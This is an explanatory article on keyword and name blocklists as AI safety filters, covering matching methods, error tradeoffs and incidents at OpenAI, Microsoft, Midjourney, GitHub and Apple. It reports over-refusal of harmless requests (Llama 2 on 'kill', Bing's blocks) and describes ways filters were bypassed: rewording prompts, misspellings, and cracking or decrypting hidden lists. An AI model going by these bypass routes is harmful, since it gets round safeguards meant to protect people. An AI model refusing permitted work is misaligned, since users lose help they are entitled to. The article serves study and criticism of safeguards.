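# Blocklists of names and keywords as an AI safety tool, and why they fail

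## What a blocklist is and where it sits in an AI system

In late November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that it stopped with an error message whenever it had to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica reported in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) that the cause was a hard-coded filter on the chatbot's output. This filter was a blocklist, which is a list of strings that trigger a refusal, an error or a deletion when they appear in a request or a result.

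Blocklists are among the simplest safety measures in AI products. Companies use them to keep a chatbot from defaming someone, or an image generator from drawing pornography or imitating a living artist. A name blocklist contains the names of people, places, brands or characters, and a keyword blocklist contains ordinary words or phrases. In both cases, software compares text with the entries and acts if it finds a match, regardless of what the text is about. What a blocklist can catch depends a good deal on where in the system this comparison happens.

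### The path of a request

A prompt is the text that a user gives to an AI system. A bare research model takes the prompt and returns an answer without any checks, but commercial products add them. A prompt filter is any check on the prompt before the model answers. Some products then apply prompt rewriting, which automatically replaces the user's prompt with an edited version. After the model produces text or an image, an output filter checks it, and the user receives whatever passes.

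OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the safeguards around DALL·E 3, an image generator built into ChatGPT. ChatGPT could decline a request, and classifiers, which are models trained to score how likely a text or image is to belong to a category, screened the conversation. ChatGPT then rewrote the request into a fuller prompt, removing the names of public figures, and more classifiers checked the finished image. OpenAI also kept blocklists for various categories, but did not state at which of these steps they applied.

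One of OpenAI's test prompts was for a picture of Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii. A name blocklist on prompts would have stopped the request. Prompt rewriting instead changed it, so the image model received a request for "a political leader" on the same beach. With rewriting, the user sees no error message and gets a picture that answers a different request. Tech Policy Press discusses this practice in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*.

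A block on the prompt is more visible than a block on the reply, though not necessarily more informative. Microsoft lets customers of its cloud service attach their own blocklists to a language model, on prompts or on replies. If a prompt contains a listed term, the service returns an error that mentions content policy in general terms and suggests modifying the prompt. If the reply contains a listed term, the text stops at the match, and the customer's software receives the status code for a successful request. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, ChatGPT responded to blocked names by erasing the part of the answer already on the screen and then showing an error.

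A list that checks prompts cannot catch a name that the model introduces itself, for example when answering a question about who holds some office. A list that checks replies can catch the name, but only after the model has generated the text. A list cannot check a finished image unless another model first turns the image into words, so image generators use classifiers to check their output. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, sent 161 prompts to five commercial image generators and met some form of moderation in about 24% of the 805 attempts. Most often the generator rejected the prompt, but sometimes it made images and withheld them. DALL·E 3, which the researchers reached through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, also returned black screens, blurred pictures, fewer pictures than usual, or a request to be more specific.

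### Spelling and meaning

Knowing roughly what the model does with text helps explain why it and a blocklist can treat the same prompt so differently.

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, splits text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. It converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image, with similar meanings given similar numbers. The model then adjusts these numbers over many rounds of calculation to account for the neighbouring pieces, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". It uses the result to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the model produces its answer one piece at a time, an output filter can stop it mid-sentence.

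A diffusion model is an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. During training, it learns to estimate the noise that engineers have added to captioned images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes a little of it and repeats. At each step, the embedding of the prompt shifts the estimate towards images whose captions had a similar meaning. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, but the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025 is autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, much as a language model does.

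In all these designs the calculation runs on embeddings, while the blocklist runs on letters. "Sofa" and "couch" have one letter in common, yet their embeddings nearly coincide and an image generator will draw much the same piece of furniture for either. A list with the single entry "sofa" stops one request and passes the other. The mismatch also runs in the opposite direction, since a list with the entry "bank" treats rivers and loans alike. (Some lists use more flexible matching than this, but they still match strings.)

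A check that reads only the prompt has to predict what the picture will show. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, about 3,500 of the images from more than 100,000 requests contained public figures, and the model occasionally drew a public figure who wasn't named in the prompt. Sometimes mentioning a type of celebrity was enough. Testers also found innocent words that led to pictures OpenAI wanted to block. OpenAI called these "visual synonyms" and considered them a weakness of prompt classifiers, so the problem isn't limited to blocklists.

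OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer name blocklist and a classifier to detect public figures in the finished images. It then tested 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce such figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. The combination clearly worked on that test set, but OpenAI tested all the measures together, so the figures don't show how much the blocklist contributed.

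### Two kinds of error

Suppose a company puts the word "shoot" on a keyword blocklist and receives 100 requests, 10 of them harmful. The list blocks 12 requests, of which six are harmful and six come from people who want to shoot a wedding video or a free throw.

A false positive is a harmless request or result that the filter blocks, like those six requests. A false negative is a harmful one that the filter lets through, like the four requests that never used the word. Precision is the share of blocked items that were harmful, here 6 out of 12, or 50%. It would be lower if harmful requests were rarer.

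Adding entries to the list would probably catch some of the missing four but also block more weddings. Other safeguards involve the same tradeoff. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of the company's new image generator on thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With only the prompt and image filters, 4.5% of results were unsafe and 5.9% were wrongful refusals. When the chat model could also refuse requests, unsafe results fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, this extra layer only lowered unsafe results from 7.1% to 6.8% and raised wrongful refusals from 0.4% to 0.7%. Readers therefore need to know what sort of requests the testers used to interpret an error rate.

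### List, classifier or learned refusal

Users tend to call anything that stops them "the filter". Three quite different mechanisms can be responsible.

A person chooses each entry on a blocklist, or approves a tool that does, and a string either matches an entry or does not. A classifier instead gives text a score, and the operator sets the score at which to block it. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes classifiers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm that rate the severity of text as safe, low, medium or high. The service blocks medium and high by default. Customers can change that threshold, and they turn on blocklists separately.

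A learned refusal is part of the model. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) describes the usual training. Developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on example conversations that people have annotated for helpfulness and safety. People also rank alternative answers from best to worst, and developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. This gives the model a tendency to decline certain requests, which nobody can remove by deleting an entry, as they could with a blocklist.

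From the outside, a blocklist is easy to confuse with a refusal the model learned in training. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, sometimes refused to answer "How do I kill a computer program?", as if "kill" were on a blocklist. Meta's *Responsible AI* page attributes this behaviour to over-generalisation in training, and the company reduced it in Llama 3 by changing the fine-tuning. When a blocked name came up in ChatGPT, a filter outside the model produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response", which sounded like the model declining. One clue was that developers could use the names freely when they reached OpenAI's models through its programming interface instead of the ChatGPT app.

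Outsiders usually have only clues of that sort. Riccio and her colleagues found that all five image generators rejected every prompt containing the word "nude" or a derivative, even a request for museum visitors looking at a sculpture. Yet several produced artistic nudity from prompts without the word. The researchers concluded from this contrast that the prompt check was "likely based on keywords". The inference is reasonable, and it is a good method to vary the word while holding the meaning steady, then do the reverse. But a crude classifier could behave in much the same way, and the researchers did not repeat their prompts to see whether the results varied.

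The companies do little to make such tests easier. The audit found Midjourney, one of the five generators, particularly hard to study because repeated flagged prompts could get an account banned. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* also say that an input may not be allowed even if it passes the automatic block, so a successful request does not reveal the rules. In the ChatGPT case, Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica did not really know why OpenAI had blocked those names, and the Ars Technica reporter defended the story in the comments.

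Developers who build on these models often get better information than their users do. Microsoft's error data identify the blocklist that matched. Google Cloud has separate codes for a blocklist match, a safety block, prohibited content, an attempt to trick the model, and "other". But an application can drop these distinctions before they reach the user. A 2025 change to Zed, a code editor, turns five of Google's codes, including the blocklist code, into the same refusal. Before the change, users received no feedback.

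### Why companies start with a list

When a product does something embarrassing or dangerous, the company needs to respond that day. Microsoft advises developers to prepare by building a way to block problem prompts and responses as close to real time as possible, and to investigate and work on a lasting solution afterwards. A blocklist fits this description very well, though Microsoft's advice does not prescribe one. In Microsoft's own service, a new term takes effect in around five minutes with no need to retrain the model, and a single list can hold 10,000 terms.

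Checking a request against a list of strings also takes far less computation than putting it through a second model. The same string gives the same result each time, which matters to a company that has promised a complainant that a false statement will not reappear. Blocks are easy to reverse, too. OpenAI lifted the one on "David Mayer" within days while other names stayed blocked.

A classifier takes much longer to get right. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI built one to recognise a single category of content, sexual images. OpenAI first labelled its training images by whether the prompt looked unsafe, but the labels were unreliable because unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures. It cleaned the data with another company's image classifier, checked 1,024 images by hand to set the threshold, and then made more training data by pasting small pieces of sexual images into harmless ones. On a difficult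 test of 64 images, many with only a small offending area, the share the classifier caught rose from 1.6% to 78.1%.

Meta similarly tells developers that blocklists are "one of the easiest ways" to prevent high-risk output, and recommends them for phrases that a model should never use, such as slurs. But it warns that they may restrict a product unreasonably, since a sexually suggestive term may also be an ordinary medical one. It considers classifiers more effective but harder to build. For blocked prompts and fixed replies, Meta advises weighing the safety benefit against the drawbacks for users until something more robust is ready. OpenAI's published safeguards have moved in that direction. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a much later image generator, describes a language model that checks requests against policy and a second model that monitors both the input and the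 finished picture. It mentions no blocklist, though OpenAI could still be using one.

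## How a list is matched against text

Two products can use the same blocklist and still block quite different requests, because they can have different rules for deciding when a piece of text matches an entry. Most of these rules and their typical mistakes are much older than chatbots.

### Substrings and whole words

The simplest rule is the substring match, in which the software looks for the entry's characters, in order, anywhere in the text. If a vegetarian recipe service puts "ham" on its list, that one entry catches "ham", "hams" and "hamburger", but it also blocks chamomile tea and champagne vinegar.

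Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. RISKS Digest (1996), an online forum about computer failures, relayed the story of Doug Blackie, who tried to register with the internet provider AOL and gave Scunthorpe as his home town. The registration program rejected the name but accepted "Sconthorpe", and AOL announced that the town would go by that name from then on.

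The problem with AOL's registration program recurred on Twitter in May 2020. Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, dominated the news for almost a week but did not appear in Twitter's list of trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes the Guardian's explanation that an anti-pornography filter had blocked his surname. Misspellings such as "#cummnings" and "#dominiccummigs" trended instead. These keep the first four letters of his surname, so the filter was presumably matching a longer string.

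A whole-word match requires the entry to stand alone, with a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the text on either side. This rule is narrower than a substring match, so it catches nothing that a substring match would miss. With the entry "ham", it lets "chamomile" and "champagne" through, but also "hams" and "hamburger", unless someone adds them as separate entries. It still blocks "ham radio", where "ham" doesn't refer to meat.

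Whole-word matching also requires software to find where each word ends. Chinese and Japanese do not normally put spaces between words, so a program has to guess the boundaries first. Programmers join words too, as in "gender_id", and whether "gender" counts as a whole word there depends on how the filter treats the underscore.

### Patterns and normalisation

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings. The pattern "gr[ae]y" matches both "gray" and "grey", and "hams?" matches both "ham" and "hams", so one entry can replace several. A regex can also make a list more selective, for instance by matching "ham" only when "recipe" appears in the same sentence, which would avoid flagging mentions of ham radio.

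A regex pattern can match words it wasn't meant to catch. People often disguise a word by replacing a letter with a symbol, so a blocklist might include "h.m" to catch "h*m". But a dot in a regex stands for any character, so the pattern also matches "him", "hem" and "hum". Such mistakes are harder to spot in a long list of patterns than in a long list of words.

A list can catch many disguised words without using patterns. A computer treats "Ham" and "ham" as different strings, as it does "café" and "cafe". The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look the same on most screens but have different character codes. Normalisation converts the text and the entries to a common form before comparing them, usually by making everything lower case, removing accents and replacing look-alike characters with one standard version. The entry "ham" then matches "HAM", "hám" and "ham" spelled with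 a Cyrillic "а".

Each conversion removes a distinction that sometimes matters. Once everything is in lower case, the recipe service's entry "turkey" blocks dishes from Turkey. Without accents, the Spanish "año" ("year") becomes "ano" ("anus"), so a Spanish blocklist may stop a New Year's greeting. Some filters also delete spaces, to catch people who spread out the letters of a word. If the filter then looks for substrings, the entry "sofa" blocks "This is of a different kind", because "is of a" becomes "isofa".

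### Near misses

Fuzzy matching counts a string as a match if it is close to an entry. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks any word whose distance from an entry is at or below it.

If the entry is "couch" and the threshold is one, the filter catches the misspelling "cowch", which differs by one substitution. It misses "cuoch", because swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits under this definition. An operator might raise the threshold to two to catch that typo.

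| Word in the prompt | Edits from "couch" | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cowch | 1 | blocked | blocked |
| coach | 1 | blocked | blocked |
| cough | 1 | blocked | blocked |
| touch | 1 | blocked | blocked |
| cuoch | 2 | passes | blocked |
| church | 2 | passes | blocked |
| could | 2 | passes | blocked |
| much | 2 | passes | blocked |

A filter that blocks every word within one edit of "couch" also stops people from asking about a cough. Allowing two edits blocks any request containing "much" or "could", which would make a chatbot nearly unusable. With the 26 letters of the English alphabet, 281 strings are exactly one edit from "couch". Most are gibberish, but short words tend to have many real words within a few edits. Long and unusual names have few, so a common compromise is to allow more edits for longer entries. The misspellings of Cummings that trended on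 Twitter were all one edit from the correct surname, so a fuzzy filter would have blocked them too.

Edit distance measures only spelling. "Sofa" is four edits from "couch" and "much" is two, so any threshold loose enough to match "sofa" also matches the unrelated word "much". Matching synonyms requires comparing meanings, for example with embeddings.

### Banning tokens during generation

All these rules check existing text, whereas a token ban acts while a language model is writing. Tokens are the short pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. Before the model picks the next token, the software sets the probability of every banned token to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

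Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 6% and "Melbourne" 4%. If the operator bans "Canberra", the other two probabilities scale up to total 100%, with "Sydney" at 60% and "Melbourne" at 40%. The reader never sees the banned word, even briefly, but gets a fluent sentence naming the wrong city, which may be worse than an error message.

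A token ban can also fail to block the intended word. Models often have several tokens for one word, such as versions with and without a capital letter or a space in front. They can also assemble a word from smaller tokens, perhaps "Canberra" from "Can" and "berra". If the operator bans "Can" as well, the model can no longer use that token to begin a question with "Can you". More careful software avoids this accidental damage to other words by banning "berra" only when it comes immediately after "Can". The model can still name a different city, such as Sydney.

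### Why users see the cut

Chat products usually show an answer while the model is still producing it. Suppose an output filter has the entry "garden gnome" and the model writes the phrase as three tokens, "garden", " gn" and "ome". The filter can't find a match until the last token arrives, and by then the first two are on the screen. The product can stop there or remove what it has shown, as ChatGPT did with the blocked names. Either way, the user learns that something in that sentence triggered a filter, and can often guess which word.

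A developer can avoid this by delaying the display. To hide every part of a 12-character entry, the software has to hold back 11 characters. That delay is barely noticeable, but Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* gives a limit of 1,000 characters per entry, and hiding an entry that long could mean holding back a long paragraph. The text that a regex matches may have no maximum length. A more selective filter waits only while the latest characters could be the start of an entry, so it would pause at "garden" and continue if the next word were "shed". Checking the complete answer before showing any of it is simpler and works for every kind of entry, but the user has to wait for the whole answer.

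### Lists in use

In 2021, GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, checked both the programmer's text and its own suggestions against a list of 1,170 words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, worked out what was on the list. NYU's *Banned* reports that it included offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users.

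Copilot stored each word on its list as a hash, a number that a fixed calculation produces from the letters, so the words were not readable in the software. To check a word, the software calculated its hash and looked for the same number on the list. *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021) is code that reproduces the calculation. The calculation starts from a set number and, for each letter, multiplies by 33 and combines the result with the letter's character code, keeping only 32 bits. The word "copilot" becomes e2ff5182 in hexadecimal.

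Hashing limits how a list can match text. "Copilots" has a different hash from "copilot", so the plural needs its own entry, and the software can't measure a word's edit distance from an entry stored only as a hash. Hashing also hides the words imperfectly. Dolan-Gavitt's code was an add-on for John the Ripper, a password-guessing program that hashes candidates until one matches. There are only about 4.3 billion possible hashes, so several strings can share one, and a person has to judge which candidate is the likely entry.

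Programmers noticed the list mainly when Copilot stopped making suggestions. In a GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that this happened in files containing "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, where both are ordinary categories of data. GitHub has since changed how it describes the safeguards. Its current account of Copilot's inline suggestions, *Application card*, describes filters for harmful or offensive content and insecure code but doesn't mention a word list, though one may still be in use.

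Apple encrypts the lists for the generative models that run on its devices. In June 2025 a programmer using the name BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies, along with scripts for extracting the keys. According to SourcePulse's *apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted*, a summary of the project, the files contain rules labelled "reject", "remove" and "regexReject". Judging by their names, these rules respectively block a text that contains a listed phrase, delete the phrase, and block a text that fits a pattern. The rules vary by region and language, and one set applies to the output of a coding model. On the forum Hacker News, the user trebligdivad noticed that one file contained many rules about death and others that ensured the correct capitalisation of Apple's brand names, so the same system can evidently both restrict subjects and enforce house style.

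These files do not explain every refusal on an Apple device. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer working with iOS 27 reported that Apple's safeguards stopped an app from processing a harmless sporting name. Either a list entry or a classifier could have caused that refusal.

Outsiders had to extract Copilot's and Apple's lists, which were the companies' own, but customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, write their own lists. According to Microsoft, they add terms one at a time in a web portal, each as plain text or a regex, and can delete them individually. Mozilla.ai's tutorial *Custom Blocklists with Azure Content Safety* builds a list of Generation Alpha slang. This is a reasonable use of a blocklist, since a business may want to exclude words that are not harmful enough for any general classifier to catch.

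In China, keyword lists are part of the national safety standard for generative AI. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text tells providers to check what users type with "keywords, classification models, and other means". If a model runs on the user's own device, the provider must use a keyword library or similar technology to review its output, and update the library regularly when the device is online.

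According to an appendix, the library should contain at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of eight risks, such as inciting subversion of state power or promoting violence and pornography, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider chooses how to distribute the other 7,500. The appendix is marked "for reference", so the 10,000 figure is less strict than people sometimes assume. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also translated an earlier technical document, which had a section on the keyword library in its main text.

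The standard guards against blocking too much. Providers need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them in a test. But this test is in the part of the standard on the model's own behaviour, so questions that a keyword filter stops before they reach the model might not count towards the 5%.

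### Upkeep

Whoever handles the latest problem adds new entries to the list. At a company that may be an engineer responding to a complaint, and on Azure it is the customer. Chinese providers also have a schedule, because the national standard's appendix calls for an update at least once a week.

Language changes faster than most lists. Readers discussing the Apple files noticed that "unalive", a common online substitute for "kill" or "die", seemed to be missing. If a company adds it, people trying to avoid the filter will probably switch to another word, which the company then has to add too. Exact matching makes the list grow faster, since each plural and misspelling needs its own entry.

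Someone has to notice that an entry is doing harm before it can be removed, and a filter produces little evidence of that harm. Olivier (2020), in *Update on filtered list posts*, explained that email filters discard suspicious messages silently because spam often carries a forged return address, so a rejection notice would go to an innocent person. The sender of a legitimate message may never learn that it was discarded. Users of an AI product at least see a refusal, but they often can't tell which word caused it. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer invited developers to send in harmless prompts that the safeguards had blocked.

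Employees also have more incentive to keep an entry than to delete it. If an employee deletes a term and a scandal follows, the connection is obvious, whereas the harm from keeping it is spread over many users who each lose one request. The reason for an entry may also be hard to recover. Under Microsoft's instructions, the customer describes the list as a whole but enters each term without an explanation. A later employee who finds a puzzling word has little reason to risk deleting it.

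Olivier was replying to Joseph Touch, a fellow member of an internet history mailing list. Touch had discovered that the Internet Society, which hosts the list, was blocking messages that contained the word "hookup". Someone had blocked the word a few years earlier, after a burst of spam. Touch suggested that the society find a more specific phrase to block, and asked members to write "hook-up" or "hook up" in the meantime.

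## Emergency blocks in image generators

Between 2022 and 2024, Midjourney and Microsoft repeatedly added words to their image generators' blocklists after public embarrassments. Typically, an offensive picture spread online and the company blocked some of the words that could produce it. Users then made the same picture with other words, or found that harmless requests no longer worked. Reporters documented these cases fairly well, even though the companies explained little, because anyone could check a block by typing the word. The products have changed a great deal since, so a word blocked in 2023 may work today.

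### Midjourney and Xi Jinping

In 2022, Midjourney banned pictures of Xi Jinping, the president of China. The rule became widely known in 2023 through *Trump, the Pope and Yoda*, an investigation by Washington Post reporters Stanley-Becker and Harwell. By then, people had used Midjourney to make viral fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest and of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, but Xi was still the only world leader whose likeness the company had banned.

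Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had explained on the chat service Discord why the company banned Xi. According to Fox News' *AI image generator Midjourney bans deepfakes*, he wrote that the company acted only after users abused the tool, and that he wanted to "minimize drama". He argued that political satire was unacceptable in China and could eventually endanger users there, and that their access to the service mattered more than anyone's ability to make satire. The rule applied worldwide, so it also stopped satire by people who faced no such risk.

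PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* reports a test of the block. Midjourney generated a photorealistic portrait of Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters. When "President Xi" replaced Biden's name in the prompt, Midjourney replied that the phrase was banned and that users who circumvented the filter could lose access. Few products name the blocked phrase. Naming it helps people who typed it innocently, but also shows others exactly what to avoid. PetaPixel saw users get past the filter by rearranging their prompts.

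Midjourney presumably threatened bans because the filter alone was easy to evade. In late 2022, Holz described the system as mostly keyword blocking, with moderators who tracked the output and responded to complaints (O'Brien, 2024, *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*). The company had only 11 employees, so it could hardly have reviewed much political satire by hand.

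### Bing Image Creator in late 2023

In autumn 2023, Microsoft added DALL·E 3 to Bing Image Creator, and people soon used it to make pictures of cartoon characters flying planes towards the World Trade Center. *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*, published in October by the technology news site 404 Media, pointed out that Bing already had heavy filters against real people, violence, terrorism and hate speech. The reporter had described the scene in ordinary words, without naming the buildings or the attack.

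*Bing users created an image of the 9/11 attack* (Mezha, 2023) reports that by 5 October Microsoft was blocking prompts that contained "World Trade Center", "Twin Towers" or "9/11". It is unclear whether Microsoft added these phrases before or after the pictures spread, but blocking them would not have stopped 404Media's picture, because its prompt contained none of them. *Controversial creation* (Walia, 2023) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that some people were using the technology "in ways that were not intended" and that the company was adding guardrails and filters.

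Within a week or so, users were complaining that Bing blocked harmless requests. In Windows Central's *Bing Dall-E 3 image creation was great for a few days*, the journalist Jez Corden reported that Bing refused to make a picture of a man breaking a server rack with a sledgehammer. It also refused zombie fan art of a kind that Corden had made the week before. One user reported losing access after asking for a cat with a cowboy hat and boots. When Corden tried Bing's "surprise me" button, which chose a picture for the user, the filter blocked the result roughly 30% of the time. Another user, whose complaint appears in PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’* (2023), wrote a prompt describing a picture that Bing had made, and the filter blocked the prompt.

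The three phrases about the attack cannot explain these refusals, since a cat in boots matches none of them. Microsoft must have tightened something else at about the same time, perhaps with a longer list, a lower classifier threshold or a stricter check of the finished image. The 30% is only a rough indication, because it comes from one journalist's clicks, without a count. Still, Microsoft can hardly have intended to block its own suggestions that often.

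The next block was on a brand name. Since at least May 2023, people had used the Bing tool to make fake film posters with Disney and Pixar logos, and in October a set of posters for an imaginary Pixar film about Hitler and the Holocaust went viral. According to a Financial Times report cited by 404 Media, a person familiar with Disney's approach said the company had reported its concerns about intellectual property. In mid-November, judging by press coverage listed in the OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023), Bing began to reject prompts containing "Disney".

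The block was brief and unstable. According to the Financial Times, Bing soon accepted the word again but no longer drew the logo accurately. When 404 Media's reporter tried on the following Monday morning, Bing rejected "Disney" again, but a description of the studio that did not name it produced a slightly blurry version of the logo. A few minutes later, Bing accepted the company's name and drew the logo perfectly. The rules changed several times while the reporter was writing the article, which described the effort as keyword "whack-a-mole".

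Microsoft did not respond to 404 Media, so the reason for the reversals is unknown. Besides embarrassment, the company risked legal costs. In September it had promised to pay if anyone sued its commercial customers for copyright infringement over what its Copilot products generated, provided the customers had used its guardrails and content filters. A block on "Disney" addresses that risk poorly, because infringement depends on whether the picture resembles a protected work, and a user can get such a picture without naming the owner.

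### Microsoft Designer in early 2024

By January 2024, Microsoft had renamed the tool "Image Creator from Designer". That month, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, which temporarily blocked searches for her name. 404 Media traced the images to the forum 4chan and a Telegram channel whose members were using Designer to make sexual pictures of celebrities.

Microsoft was under much more pressure than in the autumn. The White House responded publicly, and Windows Central's *AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift are alarming and terrible* reports an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had to act. In its first statement, which appears in 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, Microsoft said that it was investigating and that its code of conduct prohibited such sexual content. Users who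 repeatedly tried to produce it could lose access. Within days, Microsoft changed the tool, with measures that included stronger filtering of prompt text, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on 29 January.

Microsoft did not publish what it had added, so outsiders could not tell whether the stronger filter was a longer list, a better classifier or both. The rules hardly needed to change, since Microsoft already prohibited sexual content, and in October 404 Media had described a Bing tool that did not allow pictures of real people at all. Those rules had failed because some prompts for forbidden pictures were worded in ways the filter did not flag, and adding new strings blocks only the wordings that somebody has already noticed.

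The same tool was in the news again about six weeks later. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had tested it for several months and found that it produced images of demons and monsters alongside terms about abortion rights, teenagers with assault rifles, sexualised women in violent scenes, and underage drinking and drug use. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* describes a letter Jones sent in March 2024 to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accusing Microsoft of refusing to withdraw the tool despite repeated warnings. Jones also showed the images to the broadcaster CNBC.

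Microsoft then blocked "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. An 8 March update to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) dates the change to within days of the letter. Reporters at Stuff confirmed the blocks by typing the phrases, and received a message that something might have triggered Microsoft's "Responsible AI guidelines" (*Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts*, 2024). Other users saw a warning that more violations could lead to automatic suspension. Microsoft told CNBC that it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls to strengthen its filters.

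The filter also blocked "pro choce", a misspelling of "pro choice". Either an employee entered the typo or the software used fuzzy matching, but one example isn't enough to tell which. When users requested pictures of children with assault rifles, Copilot apologised and said that the picture was against its "ethical principles". That sounds like a refusal from a chat model, whereas the abortion phrases produced a notice that the system had flagged the prompt automatically, so Microsoft had probably changed more than one safeguard in the same week.

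"Pro choice" and "pro life" are names for political positions, and neither phrase is violent. The fault was in the image model, which had somehow come to associate them with monsters. Microsoft's block kept users from triggering that association by typing these phrases, but it did not change what the model had learned. Although blocking both phrases spared Microsoft an accusation of partisanship, it also prevented people from using them to illustrate articles on either side of the debate.

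Microsoft had blocked the phrases its critic had publicised, but its image generator still tended to add gore to ordinary subjects when prompts used other words. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* summarises CNBC's tests after the change. A request about a car accident could still produce bodies with mutated faces, and CNBC got a picture of Elsa, a character from Disney's *Frozen*, in front of wrecked buildings.

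### Midjourney before the 2024 election

On 13 March 2024, Holz told several hundred Midjourney users that it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit". When the Associated Press tested Midjourney that day, a request for a picture of Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach produced the warning "Banned Prompt Detected", and a second attempt triggered an "abuse alert".

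Holz did not say what prompted the block, but Midjourney was under pressure. Earlier that month the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had ranked it worst of four generators in its election tests. In February, Midjourney had not joined other leading makers of image generators in signing a voluntary pact against deepfakes that deceive voters. According to O'Brien, Holz said he had little interest in political speech and did not want to spend much time policing it. A name blocklist suits such a company because its staff don't have to judge which political images are deceptive.

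The ban was very broad. Most Midjourney prompts were public at the time, so the Associated Press could see that users had still been making pictures of Trump and Biden late the previous week. One was an abstract photograph of Trump in a tiny electric car, and another showed Biden eating ice cream. Neither could have misled a voter, but the new rule covered both. Some users complained that Midjourney had not explained the change properly.

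Holz called the measure temporary, unlike Microsoft in its statements about Bing and Designer. He doubted that it would achieve much against determined people, who could turn to other tools and train them on a particular politician. In *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that Midjourney itself still made misleading images of Biden and Trump in half of the center's later tests.

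### Rewriting the prompt

OpenAI's approach to prompts naming politicians that year was less visible to users. It blocked some prompts to DALL·E 3, but also relied on a language model to rewrite prompts without the names. OpenAI also used rewriting to improve the pictures, since a longer description usually gives an image model more detail to use.

For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) asked for a photograph of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, campaigning passionately across the country. In the rewritten prompt, he became "a Caucasian male politician" doing much the same. When they asked for a thoughtful portrait of Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, his name was replaced with "a male public figure". The rewrites kept the setting, the mood and a rough description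 of the person, so the user still got a picture of a politician at a rally.

Developers who used DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API received the rewritten prompt with the image and could not turn the rewriting off. They did not have to show that text to their own users, who might then assume that the model was bad at faces. This potential for misunderstanding is the main objection to rewriting as a safeguard.

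Rewriting prompts has advantages over blocking names. Someone who wants a generic campaign scene and happens to mention a governor still gets a useful picture, without the tool producing a convincing fake of the governor. The language model also processes the whole sentence, so it can often identify from context that a surname refers to a politician. It sometimes fails, and in a few of the rewritten prompts, J.D. Vance, the Republican candidate for vice president, became "a man named Vance".

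### The Princeton audit

Most tests of election safeguards used a few prompts on one occasion. Greene, Norton and Shapiro, all at Princeton University, studied how moderation changed over a campaign by sending the same prompts to three companies every week from 4 August to 30 November 2024. The 18 weeks covered the last three months before the presidential election and most of the month after it.

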